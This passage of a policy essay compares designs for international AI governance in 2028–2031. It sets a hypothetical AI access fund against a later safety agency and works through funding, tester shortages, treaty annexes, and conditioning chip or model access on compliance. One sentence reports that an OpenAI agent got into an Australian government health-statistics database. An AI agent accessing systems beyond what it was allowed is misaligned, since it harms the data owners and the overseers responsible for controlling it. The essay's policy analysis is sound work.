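The UN plan does not depend on a safety agency, so a fund could open years before the agency exists. In a hypothetical case, governments create an access fund in 2028 and give it $1 billion a year for three years. The fund buys access to AI models for 50 countries. With no agency to advise it, the fund hires 80 specialists to test models, and it approves 12 models. A safety agency opens in 2031. It needs $150 million a year and 120 testers, but its members agree to pay only $60 million in dues.

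The fund offers the agency the missing $90 million to test models for the fund's recipients. This money fills the budget, but it comes from the organisation whose purchases the agency has to judge. It also means that 60% of the agency's income has a purpose that its members did not choose, so the agency cannot spend $75 million a year on the leading developers' unreleased models, even if its members want it to.

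Staffing is a harder problem, because the agency cannot quickly train more experts. Suppose only 150 people with the right skills would work for a public salary. The fund already employs 80 of them, which leaves at most 70 for the agency.

The fund has also gained authority that nobody formally gave it, because ministries in 50 countries treat its approval as a safety certificate. If the agency finds two of the 12 models dangerous, no rule obliges the fund to withdraw them. The WHO's AIDS programme had a similar problem in 1987, when it told everyone to follow its strategy but the World Bank went ahead with its own work.

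The table shows the agency's position in 2031 if governments agree on nothing in advance, and under the design that each reading favours.

| Design | Agency's yearly income ($ million) | Free of conditions ($ million) | Testers available | Who can withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing agreed | 150 | 60 | 70 | The fund |
| Fund tied to the agency | 157 | 110 | 120 | The agency |
| Separate fund with its own board | 150 | 60 | 70 | The fund, after a public reply to the agency |
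| Small office for AI incidents | 15 | 15 | None needed | The fund |

### If the funds weakened the WHO

Critics of the health funds would want governments to settle an AI fund's relationship with the AI agency before the fund opened. The fund's founding agreement could reserve 5% of its spending for the future agency, transfer its testers to the agency when the agency opened, and make its approvals lapse unless the agency confirmed them. The agency would also need secure dues and a limit on earmarked money, such as 30% of its income.

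The limit on earmarked money can by itself leave the agency short of funds. If *F* is the agency's income without conditions and *c* is the limit, the most earmarked money it can accept is *cF*/(1 − *c*). With only $60 million in dues, the agency can accept $26 million, for a total of $86 million instead of the $150 million it needs. The reserved 5% adds $50 million a year without conditions. The agency can then accept $47 million in earmarked money and has $157 million in all. The fund would still provide about 60% of this, but its managers could not withhold the $50 million after an unwelcome test result. The first three years would also build up a reserve of $150 million, enough for the agency's first year.

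Gavi's early history suggests that the tie has to be a written rule, because the WHO's turns as chair did not last. Changing a fund's founding agreement later would be difficult, since the fund's board would have to vote to give up power.

There is also a general case for stronger central governance of AI. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global*, Oweke argues that the current patchwork of AI rules can create and worsen harm across borders, and that a central coordinating body could help.

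However, governments would be committing money and people to an agency before they knew whether it worked well. If the agency was slow or captured by companies, it could block useful models in 50 countries that would otherwise have had them. Cihon and colleagues warn about this kind of commitment to a badly designed body. Governments could reduce the risk with an expiry date. If no agency existed by 2033, for example, the reserve would go back to paying for access. They could also let a large majority of the fund's board suspend the tie if the agency failed to do its job.

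This answer works less well for donors. Some health donors chose separate funds because those funds gave them control, and some AI donors would probably give less to a fund that had to share its money and obey another body's decisions. The tie is worth having if those losses are small compared with the cost of building a second testing staff, but the health case doesn't show how large they would be.

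### If the funds did what the WHO could not

Supporters of Gavi and the Global Fund would open the access fund at once and give it its own board, with votes for donors, recipient countries and civil society. In the invented case, this gives 50 countries three years of access they would have missed by waiting for the agency. If acquiring basic capacity takes two to four years, as the UN estimates, some countries could have done so before the agency opened.

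A government that objected to the AI agency's safety rules might keep paying for access, as the United States kept supporting the Global Fund while in a dispute with Gavi.

Separation has a further advantage in AI, because the agency would have to judge the systems that the fund distributes. If one organisation did both, its managers might hesitate to condemn a product they had given to 50 countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) nevertheless favours combining the two roles in an International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear agency, that would share the benefits of AI, develop safeguards and monitor compliance. A combined body can offer countries those benefits in return for accepting safeguards, which an agency that only inspects cannot do. But two organisations could make the same offer if the fund agreed to follow the agency's decisions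 about who qualifies.

The most serious difficulty is that the fund judges safety on its own for three years, which Gavi never had to do. Donors will measure its success by how many countries it serves, so its managers have a reason to approve models, including some that users could download and keep.

In its first years, the fund could therefore pay only for training, data in local languages, and models that run on the supplier's computers. If the agency later rejected two of the 12 models, the fund could switch them off within days. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wants governments to have a similar power. She said in November 2026 that they should buy a model only if they can cut it off, allAfrica reports.

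This restriction leaves countries that use models on foreign computers dependent on foreign companies, a dependence that both ITS Rio and the UN want to reduce. It also does nothing to relieve the shortage of testers. The agency could buy the fund's test results, but it would then rely on the fund to judge its own purchases. Separation works best if national AI institutes lend the agency staff until it can train its own.

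### If governments' interests decide

On the third reading, governments should begin with what the leading AI powers will accept, which at present is not much. In AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), the White House adviser Michael Kratsios objects to "bureaucracies and centralised control". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that he told the UN Security Council in September that dialogue must not drift towards global governance, and that China took the opposite position. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the American government was nonetheless talking to allies about joint responses to some security threats.

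Incident reporting is the obvious place to start, since the United States and China have already agreed to warn each other of AI incidents. At the same Security Council meeting, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted fast, accurate reporting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems to verify what advanced models can do. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports all three speeches.

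In the invented case, governments might therefore create only a small office to receive and pass on incident reports, with 30 staff and $15 million a year. It would not compete with the fund for testers, but it also could not take over the fund's safety decisions. The United States might also refuse to pay for the fund. If it would otherwise have given about 36%, its share of the Global Fund's latest round, the fund would have $1.9 billion instead of $3 billion.

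If this reading is right, it matters much less whether the fund or the agency comes first. The fund's choices affect 50 countries that do not build the most advanced models. Neither organisation could restrain the leading developers unless Washington and Beijing wanted it to.

An agency that starts by doing only what the great powers accept may never do more. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective central body can block better efforts. Concessions may not even keep a powerful member in the agency. The United States left the Paris Agreement despite the concessions made to it.

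This approach also leaves out most of the world. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not by itself have warned Australia. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He has asked for a much broader framework, with common tests, transparency rules and independent evaluation of advanced models.

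Still, agreements can start small and grow. Cihon and colleagues point out that the trade and ozone agreements gained members and obligations over time. They also describe how governments can divide a subject into separate treaties, so that powerful states can join some without accepting the rest. Even if only two governments set up an incident office, it could let every country send and receive reports from the start. Its usefulness would then depend on whether the two governments reported incidents that embarrassed them. Their existing channel offers a chance to find out before anyone builds an office.

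### Leaving the hardest clause for later

Governments may be tempted to postpone the hardest part of whichever design they prefer. An AI treaty could require incident reporting but leave inspections of developers to a later annex, as governments did with pathogen sharing in the Pandemic Agreement.

The important choice is whether the main text can take effect without the annex. Suppose a leading AI state values the main text at 4 and the annex at −3.

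| Cost of the annex | Main text waits for the annex | Main text takes effect alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The state accepts both and gains 1 | The state keeps its 4 and refuses the annex |
| 5 | The state refuses both, and others lose the main text too | The state keeps its 4 and refuses the annex |

Linking the two parts gives other countries leverage only if the state would rather accept both than have neither, and negotiators rarely know whether it would. In the pandemic treaty talks, the link has kept both sides negotiating but delayed everything else. For AI, it would probably be better to start incident reporting without waiting for inspections, because the reports would be useful even if inspections never followed.

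Critics would answer that postponement lets governments take credit for a treaty without accepting its main burden. A weaker rule in the main text could keep pressure on them by applying automatically if they miss the deadline for the annex. For instance, if governments had not agreed on inspections after two years, developers would have to publish their own safety tests. As with the International Health Regulations, a determined government could still opt out, but it would have to refuse openly instead of letting the talks drag on.

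### Tying access to compliance

The second choice is whether countries must follow safety rules to receive AI technology. Ho and colleagues suggest that governments could make access to models or computing power depend on joining a safety regime. Belfield proposes a stricter version, a Secure Chips Agreement under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if the international agency had certified its regulation of advanced AI. The small number of suppliers would make this more practical. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies in the world, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for the goods that nuclear suppliers control.

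But these conditions mostly affect the wrong countries. The least developed countries do not train the most dangerous models, yet many would fail certification because they lack the staff and laws to regulate AI, just as many lacked the means to comply with the health regulations. The United States, which is home to leading developers, can decide for itself which rules they follow. A country that failed certification might turn to another supplier, perhaps through China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

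Governments could avoid some of this by attaching different conditions to different kinds of help. Every country could receive training, money to build a regulator, and access to models that suppliers can switch off. Only large numbers of advanced chips or copies of powerful models would require certification. Belfield warns that even this depends on advanced AI continuing to need enormous computing power. If developers learn to train dangerous models with little computing power or on many scattered machines, controlling chips will achieve much less.

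A condition on sellers would reach the leading developers more directly. Ho and colleagues compare this to aviation, where states can refuse flights from countries that lack international certification. In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly argued that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. According to allAfrica, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

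This works only if the participating countries are a large enough market. Suppose safety rules cost a developer $2 billion a year. If those countries bring it $1 billion in profit, it will stop selling there, and their people will lose access while the developer carries on as before elsewhere. If they bring it $5 billion, it will comply. Fifty poor countries are unlikely to be a large enough market by themselves, so they would need the European Union or another large market to apply the same condition.
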